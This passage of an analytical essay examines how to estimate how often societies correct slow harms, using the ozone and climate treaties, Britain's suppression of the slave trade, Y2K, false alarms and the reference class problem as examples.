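Treaties on ozone depletion and climate change make a useful test because the two problems are similar. Many countries emit the gases that cause them, the gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, and no country can solve either problem alone. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) asked why governments had nevertheless done so much better with ozone depletion than with climate change.

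Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to halve the use of the main CFCs by 1998, and soon agreed to phase them out completely. Developing countries got extra time and money, and countries that broke the rules faced trade sanctions. By the time Sunstein wrote, emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95 percent. Rich countries agreed in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 percent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. Developing countries had no targets, and the treaty had no comparable sanctions. The United States refused to ratify it, and emissions were rising in many countries that had ratified it.

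Sunstein's explanation is that the American government largely decided the fate of both treaties, and that it expected to gain enormously from Montreal and to lose from Kyoto. The figures below are projections from the time, in billions of dollars. The Montreal figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and are in 1985 dollars. The Kyoto figures are in 1990 dollars, and Sunstein compiled them from work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

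| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with other countries taking part | 3,575 | 21 |
| Montreal, United States acting alone | 1,373 | 21 |
| Kyoto, with other countries taking part | 12 | 325 |
| Kyoto, United States acting alone | 0 | 325 |

The United States could expect a return of about $170 for each dollar it spent on the Montreal Protocol and about 4 cents for each dollar it spent on the Kyoto Protocol. The EPA estimated large benefits from Montreal because it projected more than five million additional American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 if nobody acted. Kyoto's estimated benefits were small because Nordhaus and Boyer expected the treaty to reduce warming by only 0.03 °C by 2100.

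By the EPA's figures, the United States would have gained about $65 for each dollar it spent on the Montreal Protocol, even if no other country had joined. *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times*, a 2019 post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, describes both problems as ones in which each country's cuts would help the world but cost that country more than it gained. On the EPA's figures, that was not true of the United States and ozone, so the biggest user of CFCs had little reason to free-ride.

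The best support for Sunstein's explanation is that countries changed sides between the two treaties. Britain resisted controls on CFCs, which were an important export for the country and for the chemical company ICI. It took a leading part on climate, where its emissions had already fallen, for other reasons, to 5 percent below the 1990 level by 1997. Russia agreed to a target equal to its 1990 emissions after economic troubles had already cut them to 70 percent of that level, so it could expect to sell its unused permits. The United States led the effort on ozone under Ronald Reagan, a Republican president not known for environmentalism, but Bill Clinton signed Kyoto and never sent it to the Senate. If some governments were simply more willing than others to correct harms, they should have behaved the same way both times, but their positions followed what they expected to pay.

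Sunstein warned against drawing general conclusions from two cases. He also stressed that he was describing what officials believed, without endorsing the numbers. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully apply to climate change. He also thought Sunstein had underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than cause ozone depletion, and how much more action climate change would require. They disagree about how to measure difficulty, but both treat climate change as the harder problem.

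The figures also apply only to the treaties, which were particular attempts to correct the harms. Kyoto promised small benefits partly because its cuts were modest and left out the countries whose emissions were growing fastest. Sunstein thought that a better agreement would be in the world's interest. Physics Today's *Does Reagan's cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012) reported him as saying that economists of diverse views expected the benefits of a sensible agreement to greatly outweigh its costs. The hard part was getting enough countries to accept one, because of the conflict and free-riding that Schubert listed.

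Some critics have denied that Montreal was a bargain. About a decade after the treaty, *Doomsday Déjà vu*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns against regulation, argued that the threat had been less serious than claimed, the costs substantial and compliance inconsistent. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits a hundredfold, they would still have exceeded its projected cost of $21 billion. Sunstein reports that the actual cost was lower, because companies found substitutes faster and more cheaply than anyone had expected.

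Since 2007 the gap between the ozone and climate cases has narrowed a little. Countries have phased out nearly all the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol controls, and in 2022 scientists expected the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066. The fifteen countries that belonged to the European Union in 1997 together beat their Kyoto targets, though Sunstein had expected most members to miss theirs. The recession after 2008 helped, and some of the fifteen had to buy credits abroad. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto treaty. Worldwide, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60 percent higher than in 1990, so climate change is still uncorrected. But solar power has become far cheaper since 2007, so climate change may not stay as hard to correct as it was when Sunstein compared the treaties.

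### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Britain's suppression of the Atlantic slave trade is the best counterexample to the idea that societies correct only the harms that are cheap to correct. British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar, which depended on slave labor. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 anyway. When other countries did not follow, the Royal Navy spent decades trying to stop their slave ships.

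In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost 1.78 percent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it, mostly from disease. For comparison, the development aid that rich countries gave without commercial strings averaged 0.23 percent of their national income between 1975 and 1996.

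Most of the 1.78 percent is income that Britain never received. Ships, diplomats and courts cost only 0.05 percent a year, and compensation to slave owners another 0.09 percent. The larger items include the lost slave trade (0.55 percent), lower exports to the West Indies (0.54 percent) and higher sugar prices (0.24 percent). The individual items add up to 1.95 percent. The difference equals the 0.17 percent that Kaufmann and Pape list for lost exports to West Africa, which they may have left out of the total because it overlaps with the loss of the slave trade.

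These estimates are less certain than the naval budget because they depend on assumptions about how much Britain would have earned if it had kept trading slaves. But voters did bear costs. The £20 million compensation in 1833 was expected to require a 4 percent rise in taxes for ten years. Between 1835 and 1846, protecting sugar grown by free labor cost British consumers at least £5 million a year.

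The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that slavery on the sugar islands was already in decline and that abolition served British capitalism, which would make the trade an easy harm to correct. Kaufmann and Pape regard this argument as discredited, and sugar output reached a new high in 1805, just before the ban. The legal scholar Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, also concludes that people deliberately wiped out the trade and sacrificed a great deal to do so. Gwee and Tan studied the votes in Parliament on ending the naval patrols against the trade and found that ideology was the main factor explaining support for keeping them, according to *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

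The campaign was expensive, but Britain had by far the strongest navy and could do much of the work without waiting for other countries to contribute, an advantage few other campaigns have had. Even so, slave traders escaped by sailing under other flags, searches of French ships caused a diplomatic crisis in the 1840s, and Britain fought a short war with Brazil in 1850. Ships carried about 2.1 million slaves across the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850. Someone assessing the campaign in 1845 would have called it a failure. The trade ended only in 1867, and Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with ending about 80 percent of it.

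Luck also helped the antislavery campaign. Its core supporters were Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England. Their three largest denominations made up only about 3.5 percent of English adults in 1807. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the Dissenters saw slavery as one part of a corrupt order that endangered their own country's soul. They succeeded because British politics was so evenly balanced that the main parties several times needed their support. Kaufmann and Pape suspect that voters will almost never bear the costs of such a campaign purely for the sake of foreigners.

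They chose this case because it was the most expensive they could find, and they say it is the only one that clearly fits their definition of costly moral action abroad, so they openly selected on the outcome. Geddes thinks this is a reasonable way to develop a theory but not to test one. In the example of 100 harms, the slave trade would be one of the six hard harms that societies corrected, and we can't tell from it whether those were six out of 60 or 600.

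### Judging difficulty before the outcome

Harms tend to look easy to correct once people have corrected them, while the harms that remain look hard. A researcher who judged difficulty this way would find that societies correct only the easy harms, but the finding would be true by definition. Denrell described a similar habit in business, where people take a decision as a sign of visionary management if it turns out well and of recklessness if it turns out badly (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2004).

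To avoid this, the researcher has to judge how hard a harm was to correct from what people said before they knew the outcome. After two chemists warned about CFCs in 1974, an executive of DuPont, the largest producer, told a Senate panel that the danger was "purely speculative". European industry warned that controls would destroy tens of thousands of jobs. In 1982 some American negotiators said that, given what they now knew, they would not have banned CFCs in aerosols. The harm looks hard to correct on this evidence, but easy on the EPA's projections from the late 1980s.

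Ozone depletion became easier to correct partly because of earlier action. The United States banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978, which gave its chemical companies a reason to look for substitutes and less to lose from a treaty. A researcher who scored how easy ozone depletion was to correct in 1987 would partly be measuring the results of that action and treating them as proof that the harm had always been easy to correct. It would be fairer to score each harm as it stood when people first seriously proposed to act.

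What people said at the time about the cost of a correction may be unreliable, because supporters play it down and opponents exaggerate it. Kaufmann and Pape note that leaders of the campaign against slavery usually minimized the cost of each new step, while their opponents publicized it energetically. Before the Senate could consider Kyoto, a Clinton administration analysis put the rise in an average family's energy bill at $70 to $110 a year, while an industry-funded study put the average cost per household at $2,700. The two figures measure slightly different things, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. A researcher could rely on people with no stake in the matter, or average both sides' claims, as long as the same rule applied to harms that societies corrected and harms that they did not.

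Someone who knows that the ozone layer is recovering will find it hard to read old documents about it as if the outcome were still unknown. Removing the names of the harms from the documents would help with obscure ones, but most readers would recognize the famous ones. The cleanest method would be to rate now how hard today's uncorrected harms are to correct, then check in thirty years which ones were corrected.

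If difficulty decides which harms societies correct, then harms that people rated easy to correct beforehand should have a much higher correction rate, on a list that includes the uncorrected ones. A large gap would show up in a small sample. If the rates were 80 and 10 percent, a researcher with ten harms of each kind would expect about eight corrections among the easy ones and one among the hard ones. If difficulty made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. If the true rates were 50 and 30 percent, the researcher would need about ninety harms of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Few people have listed that many slow harms, let alone rated them.

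Another test is whether societies usually correct a harm soon after correcting it becomes cheaper. That would be good evidence that difficulty matters, while long delays after a cheap remedy exists would be evidence against it. In 1986, American producers became willing to accept international limits on CFCs, apparently because they had made progress on substitutes, and the treaty followed a year later. But Algeria sold leaded gasoline for cars until 2021, although Japan had stopped using it by the late 1980s and other countries could have bought the same unleaded fuel.

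## Prevented harms, false alarms and other errors in the opposite direction

Successes can drop out of the record as well. When people stop a harm before it does any damage, there are no victims, and people may later remember the warning as a panic. Some writers also set out to collect failures, and this selection makes societies look worse than they are, just as selecting successes makes them look better.

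### Harms that people prevented early

In 1960 a drug company asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in West Germany. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. By the end of 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company later withdrew its application. Thalidomide harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States. People know what Kelsey prevented because other countries had sold the drug. If every country had turned it down, nobody would know that regulators had averted a disaster.

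In the earlier example, societies corrected 300 of 1,000 slow harms, and a list included half of the corrected ones and a twentieth of the rest, so corrections made up 81 percent of the list. There could also be 400 harms that somebody prevented at the start, four of which reached the list. If prevention counts as correction, societies then dealt with 700 of 1,400 harms, or 50 percent. The list would still show 81 percent, so it would exaggerate the success rate by 31 percentage points instead of 51. A compiler who listed half of all the visible harms, corrected or not, and the same four prevented ones would have 154 successes among 504 entries, or 31 percent, and would make societies look worse than they are.

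The figure of 400 is invented, and nobody can supply a real one. An optimist can assume any number of prevented harms, just as a pessimist can assume any number of unnoticed ones.

A researcher needs to include prevented harms when estimating the chance that a harm experts only foresee will ever do much damage, but should leave them out when estimating the chance that people will correct a harm that is already doing damage.

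### The year-2000 computer bug

The year-2000 bug, or Y2K, is the best-known harm that people may have prevented, though they still disagree about whether they did. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), traced it to the 1950s and 1960s, when computer memory was so expensive that programmers stored years as two digits. They expected newer software to replace theirs long before 2000, but much of it stayed in use, and a computer that read 2000 as 1900 could make serious mistakes.

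Governments and companies spent between $200 billion and $500 billion on Y2K repairs, according to the *Slate* article *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*. The failures were small when the date changed to 2000. For example, one man in New York was billed $91,000 in late fees on a rented video.

Skeptics concluded that the money spent on Y2K repairs had been wasted, since countries such as Italy and Paraguay had spent little and seemed to do as well as the United States, which had spent $100 billion. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* replies that software companies distributed repairs worldwide, which protected people who had not prepared. Jones, in *How the Internet Reduced Y2K Damages*, adds that programmers shared lists of faults and solutions online. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* notes that poorer countries depended less on computers. Some failures may also have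 gone unreported. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate's Y2K committee, said many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems.

These replies are plausible, but they make it hard for any evidence to count against the repairs. If the repairs protected even the countries that made none, the good results in those countries are not evidence either way.

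The Australian economist John Quiggin, a skeptic at the time, argued that most organizations should treat the Y2K bug like any other and fix problems as they appeared. In *Y2K*, a blog post written twenty-five years later, he recalls a forecast that about 30 percent of the failures would happen before 2000, because computers would already be making calculations about later dates. Many schools and small businesses had done nothing to prepare, so if the forecast was right, a noticeable number of them should have had failures during 1999. That did not happen, which is good evidence that the bug was harmless for most of them.

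It is weak evidence about banks, hospitals and welfare offices, which ran old programs of their own and had mostly repaired them. In a comment on Quiggin's post, a software engineer who had worked on laboratory systems wrote that his team had found faults that would have affected companies testing samples from millions of patients. Quiggin accepted that the repairs had been a success for large organizations that relied on correct dates. By Quiggin's account, the Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted* (2000), took a similar view. The report claimed success for the repairs but concluded that small businesses had been right to wait for failures. Quiggin also says that almost no serious peer-reviewed research compared the costs and benefits of the alternatives.

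In the Y2K case, people most likely prevented real damage in some large systems and wasted money checking microwave ovens. Someone compiling a list of cases who has to give Y2K a single label could call it a correction or a false alarm. Schubert chose the more flattering label, listing Y2K among the catastrophes that determined people had averted.

### Casebooks of failures

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a volume of 14 case studies of hazards such as asbestos, ozone-depleting chemicals and mad cow disease. In all 14, early warnings existed but governments did not act on them in time. The editors sensibly chose such cases because they wanted to learn from mistakes, but this means the book would include no examples of timely action even if governments nearly always acted in time.

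The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) also covers deliberately chosen topics, including leaded gasoline, the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, and tobacco smoke. The editor, the editorial team and an advisory board chose them with members of the agency's scientific committee and of the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy that studies hazards at work and in the environment. They then asked experts who had already studied each case to write about it. An expert who has spent years on a hazard is likely to know it well and also to think that governments should have acted sooner.

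Some of the harms that these books list as failures were eventually corrected. Ozone depletion is one of the 14 failures in the 2001 volume, and it is also a favorite example of people who think that societies correct slow harms. Both descriptions are accurate, because governments agreed to limit the chemicals 13 years after the first warning and then phased them out. Leaded gasoline for cars is in the 2013 volume, and no country sells it any more. These cases count as successes if eventual correction is enough, but as failures if correction has to be prompt.

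A researcher also cannot cancel the errors by combining a list of successes with a casebook of failures. Forty successes and 14 failures would give a correction rate of 74 percent, but that figure would only reflect how many cases each compiler chose to include.

### How false alarms distort the count

A false alarm is a warning about a harm that turned out not to be real, and someone compiling cases of corrected harms can mistake one for a success. In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu similar to the strain that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million Americans got the vaccine before the authorities suspended the program because the vaccine seemed to be causing a rare nerve disease. The epidemic never came, as Hansen and Tickner (2013)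 recount in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. Someone who knew only that experts warned of an epidemic, the government acted and no epidemic followed would probably count this as a disaster averted.

Someone compiling cases can also mistake a false alarm for a harm that society failed to correct. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested that the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) might cause autism. Large studies later found no link, and health agencies recommended the vaccine throughout. A count of warnings that governments ignored would have to include this one, even though they were right to ignore it.

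Suppose 60 of 100 warnings are about real harms, and societies correct 20 of those harms, or a third. The other 40 warnings are false alarms. If a compiler includes all 100 warnings, and governments act on 30 of the false alarms, counting those actions as corrections makes the correction rate appear to be 50 percent. If governments act on none of the false alarms, the rate appears to be 20 percent. To get the right rate, the compiler has to identify the false alarms and exclude them.

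### The 88 alleged false alarms

The EEA's first volume did not cover government precautions that later proved unnecessary, because its editors had asked industry representatives for cases and received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner took up the subject in the second volume. Critics of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act on a serious risk before the evidence is conclusive, often say that it leads to a great deal of needless regulation. Hansen and Tickner wanted to know whether the critics' own examples supported this.

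They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", looked through websites, and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. This gave them 88 alleged cases, most of them from four works. A case counted as genuine only if regulators had suspected a risk and taken measures against it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label, and later evidence showed with "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. The phrase comes from a scale used by climate scientists, where it means a confidence of 67 to 95 percent.

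For each case they looked first for a verdict from an international body such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, and then for journal articles. They sorted the 88 cases as follows.

| Category | Cases | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | People were exposed to a real hazard | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones and brain tumors |
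| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Governments took no measures | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics considered only some of the dangers | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Regulators acted on a risk that was not there | Saccharin |

The four false alarms were swine flu, southern corn leaf blight, saccharin and food irradiation. Fear of the blight, a crop disease, led the US Department of Agriculture to have too much corn planted in 1971. The blight returned, as officials expected, but did far less damage than the year before, probably because the weather had changed. Saccharin got a warning label in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later found that it does not affect people in the same way. The FDA was reluctant to let food producers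 kill germs with radiation. Only saccharin and food irradiation resemble slow harms, since officials feared the flu and the blight for a single season.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with failures to act. They add that in most of the four cases, officials could not have known at the time that the risk was not real.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner first published the analysis in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Critics think their method made false alarms hard to find. Cox objected the same year, in *Regulatory False Positives*, that they had called many risks "real" without any demonstrated harm, and had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as causes. The Scientific Alliance, in a commentary published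 by Cambridge Network, complained that their definition of a false positive excludes every scare that did not lead to regulation, and that "high confidence" was the researchers' own judgment.

Some of the classifications support the critics. Hansen and Tickner count the seasoning monosodium glutamate among the 28 real risks, although the FDA regards it as generally safe. They count the sweetener cyclamate, which the United States banned around 1970 after tests on rats, as undecided. In 1985 an American scientific panel found that cyclamate did not seem to cause cancer by itself but might strengthen other causes, so whether the case is undecided or a false alarm depends on how strict the judge is. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently. If all 32 undecided cases were false alarms, false alarms would make up 36 of the 88 cases, or 41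 percent, instead of 5 percent.

Hansen and Tickner's definition leaves out scares that governments ignored, which makes sense for a study of needless regulation. For a correction rate, the MMR scare is as much a false alarm as saccharin. But not all 11 unregulated alarms were false. One concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

However they are sorted, the 88 cases cannot show how often warnings are false, because they include only warnings that somebody had already called false. The study does show that such accusations are unreliable. Even if several of the disputed cases were not real dangers, at least a quarter of the 88 were, including ozone depletion, global warming and secondhand smoke as a cause of lung cancer. The comparison with failures to act is weaker, because Hansen and Tickner counted false alarms in one literature and took the failures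 mainly from casebooks, so the two numbers do not come from the same set of cases.

Hansen and Tickner give two reasons why genuine cases of needless regulation might be scarce. Some companies recruit experts to dispute any risk from their products, which would produce many unfounded accusations of needless regulation. Agencies also try harder to avoid regulating something harmless than to avoid missing something dangerous. If that is true, needless regulation is rare partly because agencies accept a greater risk of missing real harms.

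Hansen and Tickner's result has since reappeared in a very different form. In *Blindsided by Change*, a report for the Environmental Law Institute, Olson and Rejeski (2017) state that the EEA examined 88 slow-moving environmental problems and found that 84 were cases of "clear policy failure", in which problems kept worsening despite years of warnings. Their note cites the EEA's 2013 report without a page number. The figure of 84 is almost certainly 88 minus Hansen and Tickner's four genuine false alarms.

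The remaining 84 cases are not failures to act. They include 32 in which scientists had not settled whether there was a risk, and the MMR scare, in which doing nothing was correct. In many others, governments had acted and were accused of doing too much. Some were not slow problems, such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and a cholera outbreak in Peru. Olson and Rejeski describe acid rain and ozone depletion, both among the 88, as threats that emerged fairly quickly.

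A reader who took the sentence at face value would conclude that societies correct about 5 percent of slow harms. Even that figure would be wrong, because the four remaining cases involved no harm to correct.

### Sampling warnings when people make them

A commenter on Schubert's *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* proposed gathering a representative sample of warnings. This requires a source that was complete before anyone knew the outcomes, such as a list of all the hazards on which a parliament held hearings in 1975. A researcher would draw warnings from it at random and follow each for a fixed period, say thirty years. For Y2K, a suitable source would be the Senate committee's 1999 report, which called the bug a "worldwide collective crisis" about ten months before anyone could know whether that was true.

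Since the list is finished first, a case's later fame cannot affect whether it is included. The list will contain warnings that people heeded so well that nothing happened, warnings that everyone ignored and then forgot, and false alarms, which the researcher can identify and remove before calculating a rate.

The method cannot find harms that nobody warned about, or faults that an engineer fixed without telling anyone. Its results also depend on the source, because newspapers prefer frightening stories and a medical journal will have little on fish stocks. Harms that attract many warnings will also be drawn too often. If a journal printed 100 articles on smoking and one on an industrial solvent, an article drawn at random would be a hundred times as likely to be about smoking as about the solvent. The researcher can avoid this by grouping the warnings by harm and then drawing at random from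 the harms.

When people act on a warning and no damage follows, as with Y2K, either they prevented the harm or there was never going to be one, and sampling cannot remove this uncertainty. Suppose a researcher follows 100 warnings, each about a different harm. Societies visibly correct 30 of the harms and fail to correct 40, and 10 of the warnings are clearly false. In the other 20 cases, people act and nothing happens. If they prevented all 20 harms, the correction rate is 50 out of 90, or 56 percent. If all 20 were false alarms, it is 30 out of 70, or 43 percent. Comparing people who acted with people who did not can sometimes show which happened, as it did for thalidomide. Otherwise the researcher should report both figures.

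In a 2004 book, the sociologist Allan Mazur went back to warnings about the health risks of technology from 1948 to 1971 and asked which had been true. Estimating how often societies correct such harms also requires knowing what they did about the true warnings.

Nobody can work out by reasoning alone which way existing lists are biased, but even a modest sample of warnings would show it. Historians may remember triumphs better than neglected problems, but large failures with many victims are easy to write about, and asbestos and tobacco have filled many books. Suppose a researcher follows 200 real harms that people warned about in 1975, finds that societies corrected 80 of them, or 40 percent, and then checks which of the 200 appear in today's histories. If the histories mention 40 of the corrected harms and 12 of the uncorrected ones, readers will think that societies correct 77 percent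 of slow harms. If the histories mention 40 corrected harms and 90 uncorrected ones, readers will think the figure is 31 percent.

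## How to define the reference class and calculate a correction rate

A researcher who has followed 200 harms for decades still has to decide which ones societies have corrected. That depends on what counts as a harm, whether to count by country or worldwide, when to start measuring, how much a harm must shrink, and how long societies have to shrink it. Sensible people can make these choices differently and draw opposite conclusions from the same events, as two readers did in the comments on *Review of Scott Adams’ “How to Fail at Almost Everything”* when they argued about whether tobacco and the Atlantic slave trade refute Adams's law that people fix any disaster they see coming.

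### Two verdicts on tobacco and the slave trade

One of the two defended the law against these examples, writing that the British Empire had banned the slave trade twenty years after Quakers set up a society to abolish it in 1787. The defender added that regulation and education had cut the death toll from smoking in the United States within a few decades. The critic answered that traders had enslaved more and more people from about 1515 until the 1790s, and that annual deaths from smoking were still rising worldwide.

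They agreed on most of the facts and disagreed mainly because they were measuring different things. The defender did make one serious factual error, writing that the rest of Europe's slave trade collapsed soon after Britain's ban. Ships went on carrying slaves across the Atlantic for another sixty years.

The defender and the critic first disagreed about whose values decide what counts as a harm. The defender thought it odd to blame earlier Christians for not responding to something that only an abolitionist would have called a disaster. The critic replied that if we judge slavery to have been a disaster, then it was one, and people who thought otherwise 400 years ago were wrong. The enslaved people already knew it was a disaster. Either standard can be useful. Using the values of the time shows how often societies correct what they themselves regard as harms, while using ours adds harms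 that nobody was trying to correct, which will usually lower the rate.

Values also affect what people measure. The defender thought the main remaining problem with smoking in the United States was that smokers passed the cost of their illnesses on to the government. The critic did a rough calculation with a campaign group's figures, which are now more than a decade old. Smoking cost taxpayers $71 billion a year. It also killed about 400,000 smokers a year, who each lost about 13 years of life, a loss worth $260 billion at a guessed $50,000 per year of life. Someone who tracks taxpayer costs and someone who tracks deaths could reach different verdicts, because a government can cut its spending on sick smokers without saving any of them.

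The defender also counted by country. On this view, the United States had dealt with its smoking disaster, while developing countries had separate crises and would probably follow the American example soon. The critic saw no reason to give deaths in poor countries a different weight. The critic added that if the best one could say of those countries was that things would start to improve soon, then things there were still getting worse.

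The choice of unit can affect a correction rate more than anything else in the count. Leaded gasoline for cars, which societies finished phasing out in 2021, is one correction if the unit is the world and nearly 200 if the unit is the country. A list that counted leaded gasoline by country and climate change once, for the whole world, would show a correction rate of over 99 percent. The defender raised a similar difficulty about the Mongol invasions, which another reader had listed as a disaster that nobody fixed in time. The defender wrote that the Mamluks who ruled Egypt prepared an excellent defense, while China's Song dynasty watched the threat grow for decades. The invasions could count as one disaster or several, with different outcomes.

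The defender and the critic also disagreed about the starting date. The defender counted from 1783, when, by the defender's account, the Quakers decided that slavery was immoral. A group of Quakers in Pennsylvania had condemned it in writing in 1688, so even the date of the first objection is debatable. The critic thought the starting date should not depend on when the Quakers objected, because slave traders had always known what they were doing to people. The critic wrote that someone who deliberately set fire to a house could hardly claim to have averted a disaster by calling the fire brigade in time to save most of it.

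For harms that nobody intended, the starting date matters just as much. Governments agreed to limit CFCs 13 years after the first warning but more than 50 years after the chemicals went on sale. Counting from the warning measures how quickly people respond once they know, while counting from the start of the harm also includes the time they take to find out.

The critic proposed that a problem must at least not be getting worse to count as fixed. That is a reasonable minimum, but some disasters meet it. Once a fish stock has collapsed, for example, the damage stops growing because there is little left to lose. Requiring the harm to end completely is too strict, since even the ozone treaty would have failed that test for decades while it was working well. Requiring the harm to halve is a middle course, but the threshold is arbitrary and the result depends on how the harm is measured. The share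 of the world's adults who use tobacco has fallen from about a third in 2000 to about a fifth, but because the population has grown, the number of users is still above one billion.

The definition of a correction also requires that the reduction last and result from deliberate action. Inflation in Chile dropped for two years around 1960 and then returned, so the drop should not count. The fall in Russia's greenhouse gas emissions in the 1990s should not count either, because it came from economic collapse. As the critic pointed out, Adams's law is looser because it covers any disaster that gets fixed, no matter who fixes it or how.

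Finally, the count needs a time limit. The critic set 2000 as the latest date by which deaths from smoking should have peaked, because by then they had started to fall in developed countries and could have done so everywhere. The reasoning is fair, but the critic chose the date after it had passed, knowing who had met it. Adams set no limit, so a defender can describe any failure as a correction that has not happened yet.

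The table shows how long the correction took under several combinations of these choices.

| Harm | Area | Clock starts | Test | When the harm passed | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade | British Empire | 1787, abolition society | Legal ban | 1807 | 20 |
| Slave trade | Whole Atlantic | 1787, abolition society | Halved for good | About 1850 | About 63 |
| Slave trade | Whole Atlantic | About 1515, early voyages | Ended | 1867 | About 350 |
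| Smoking | United States | 1964, Surgeon General's report | Share of adults who smoke halved | About 2004 | About 40 |
| Smoking | United States | 1950, first strong evidence | Share of adults who smoke halved | About 2004 | About 54 |
| Smoking | World | 1950, first strong evidence | Deaths no longer rising | Not yet, by the critic's account | Open |

If societies have fifty years to correct a harm, the slave trade counts as corrected in the British Empire but not across the whole Atlantic. American smoking counts as corrected if the fifty years start in 1964 but not if they start in 1950.

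On nearly every point, the defender's choices made the response look quicker and the critic's made it look slower, though there is no sign that either did this on purpose. The critic was only looking for counterexamples, so had good reason not to settle every definition. Calculating a rate, however, requires treating every harm on the list the same way, including the ones that are hard to classify. The critic left out the Mongols and Hitler as "harder to call", which did not weaken the argument, but dropping every hard case without saying so can change a rate a great deal.

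### The reference class problem

Even after a researcher has reached a verdict on every past harm, someone forecasting a new harm must still decide which of the old ones to compare it with. AI-driven disempowerment, for example, could be grouped with all slow harms, with harms from new technology, with harms that enrich the people who cause them, or with losses of political power. In the earlier example of 100 harms, societies corrected 38 percent overall, but 80 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones. The base rate for a new harm that is hard to correct is therefore 38 percent if the forecaster compares it with all harms, and 10 percent if they compare it only with hard ones.

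Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It arises when an event can be classified in several ways and its probability depends on the classification. They usually regard it as a difficulty for frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens in a series of cases, and many consider it fatal to that view. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that versions of the main rival views have the same difficulty. For instance, subjectivists, who treat probability as a person's degree of belief, must specify which frequencies to use if they say that beliefs should follow the known frequencies. Subjectivists who require only that a person's beliefs be consistent avoid the problem, but the resulting probabilities are a poor guide to action.

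Hájek argues that every probability is conditional, so there is no single chance that societies will correct a harm. There is one chance given that it is a slow harm and another given that it is a slow harm from which powerful companies profit, and both can be right. The 38 and 10 percent figures therefore don't contradict each other. Hájek accepts that this doesn't settle which of the two someone should act on.

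A narrower reference class resembles the new harm more closely but contains fewer cases, so its correction rate is harder to estimate. This limits the common approach of using the narrowest class with good data. If societies corrected 40 of 100 harms, the true rate probably lies between about 30 and 50 percent. If they corrected 2 of the 5 that most resemble the new harm, the true rate for that class could be from about 5 to 85 percent.

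Statisticians choose among reference classes with formulas that give a class a higher score for predicting known outcomes well and a lower one for dividing cases too finely. These formulas leave less room for personal preference, but they cannot make up for harms missing from the list, and with a few dozen cases they will often fail to show which class is better.

The greater danger is that people choose the class after seeing the answer. If someone tries six classes, each with 20 different harms and a true correction rate of 40 percent, luck alone will on average produce a highest observed rate of about 54 percent and a lowest of about 26 percent. An optimist and a pessimist could then each accurately report the rate for a class that suits them. With real data, people can easily do this without noticing, because there are good arguments for most classes after the fact.

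A reference class can also have the outcome built into it. People tend to judge how seriously a society took a harm by whether it did anything, so the class "harms that society took seriously" tends to favor harms that society acted on. Adams's "plenty of advance notice" can have the same problem.

### Written rules for including harms

The best protection is to write the rules down and publish them before looking up any outcomes. A workable set might be:

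1. Take harms only from a source that was complete before anyone knew how they would turn out, such as the parliamentary hearings of 1975 in the previous section.
2. Include a harm if it built up over at least ten years and, on present evidence, killed at least 1,000 people a year at its worst or did comparable damage. Note separately whether people at the time regarded it as a harm.
3. Count each harm once, for the whole area it affected. For a count by country, divide every harm by country and include the countries that did nothing.
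4. Start the clock at the first published warning that named both the harm and its cause.
5. Treat a harm as corrected when deliberate action has cut it to half its peak and kept it there for ten years.
6. Report the share corrected after 25 years and after 50.
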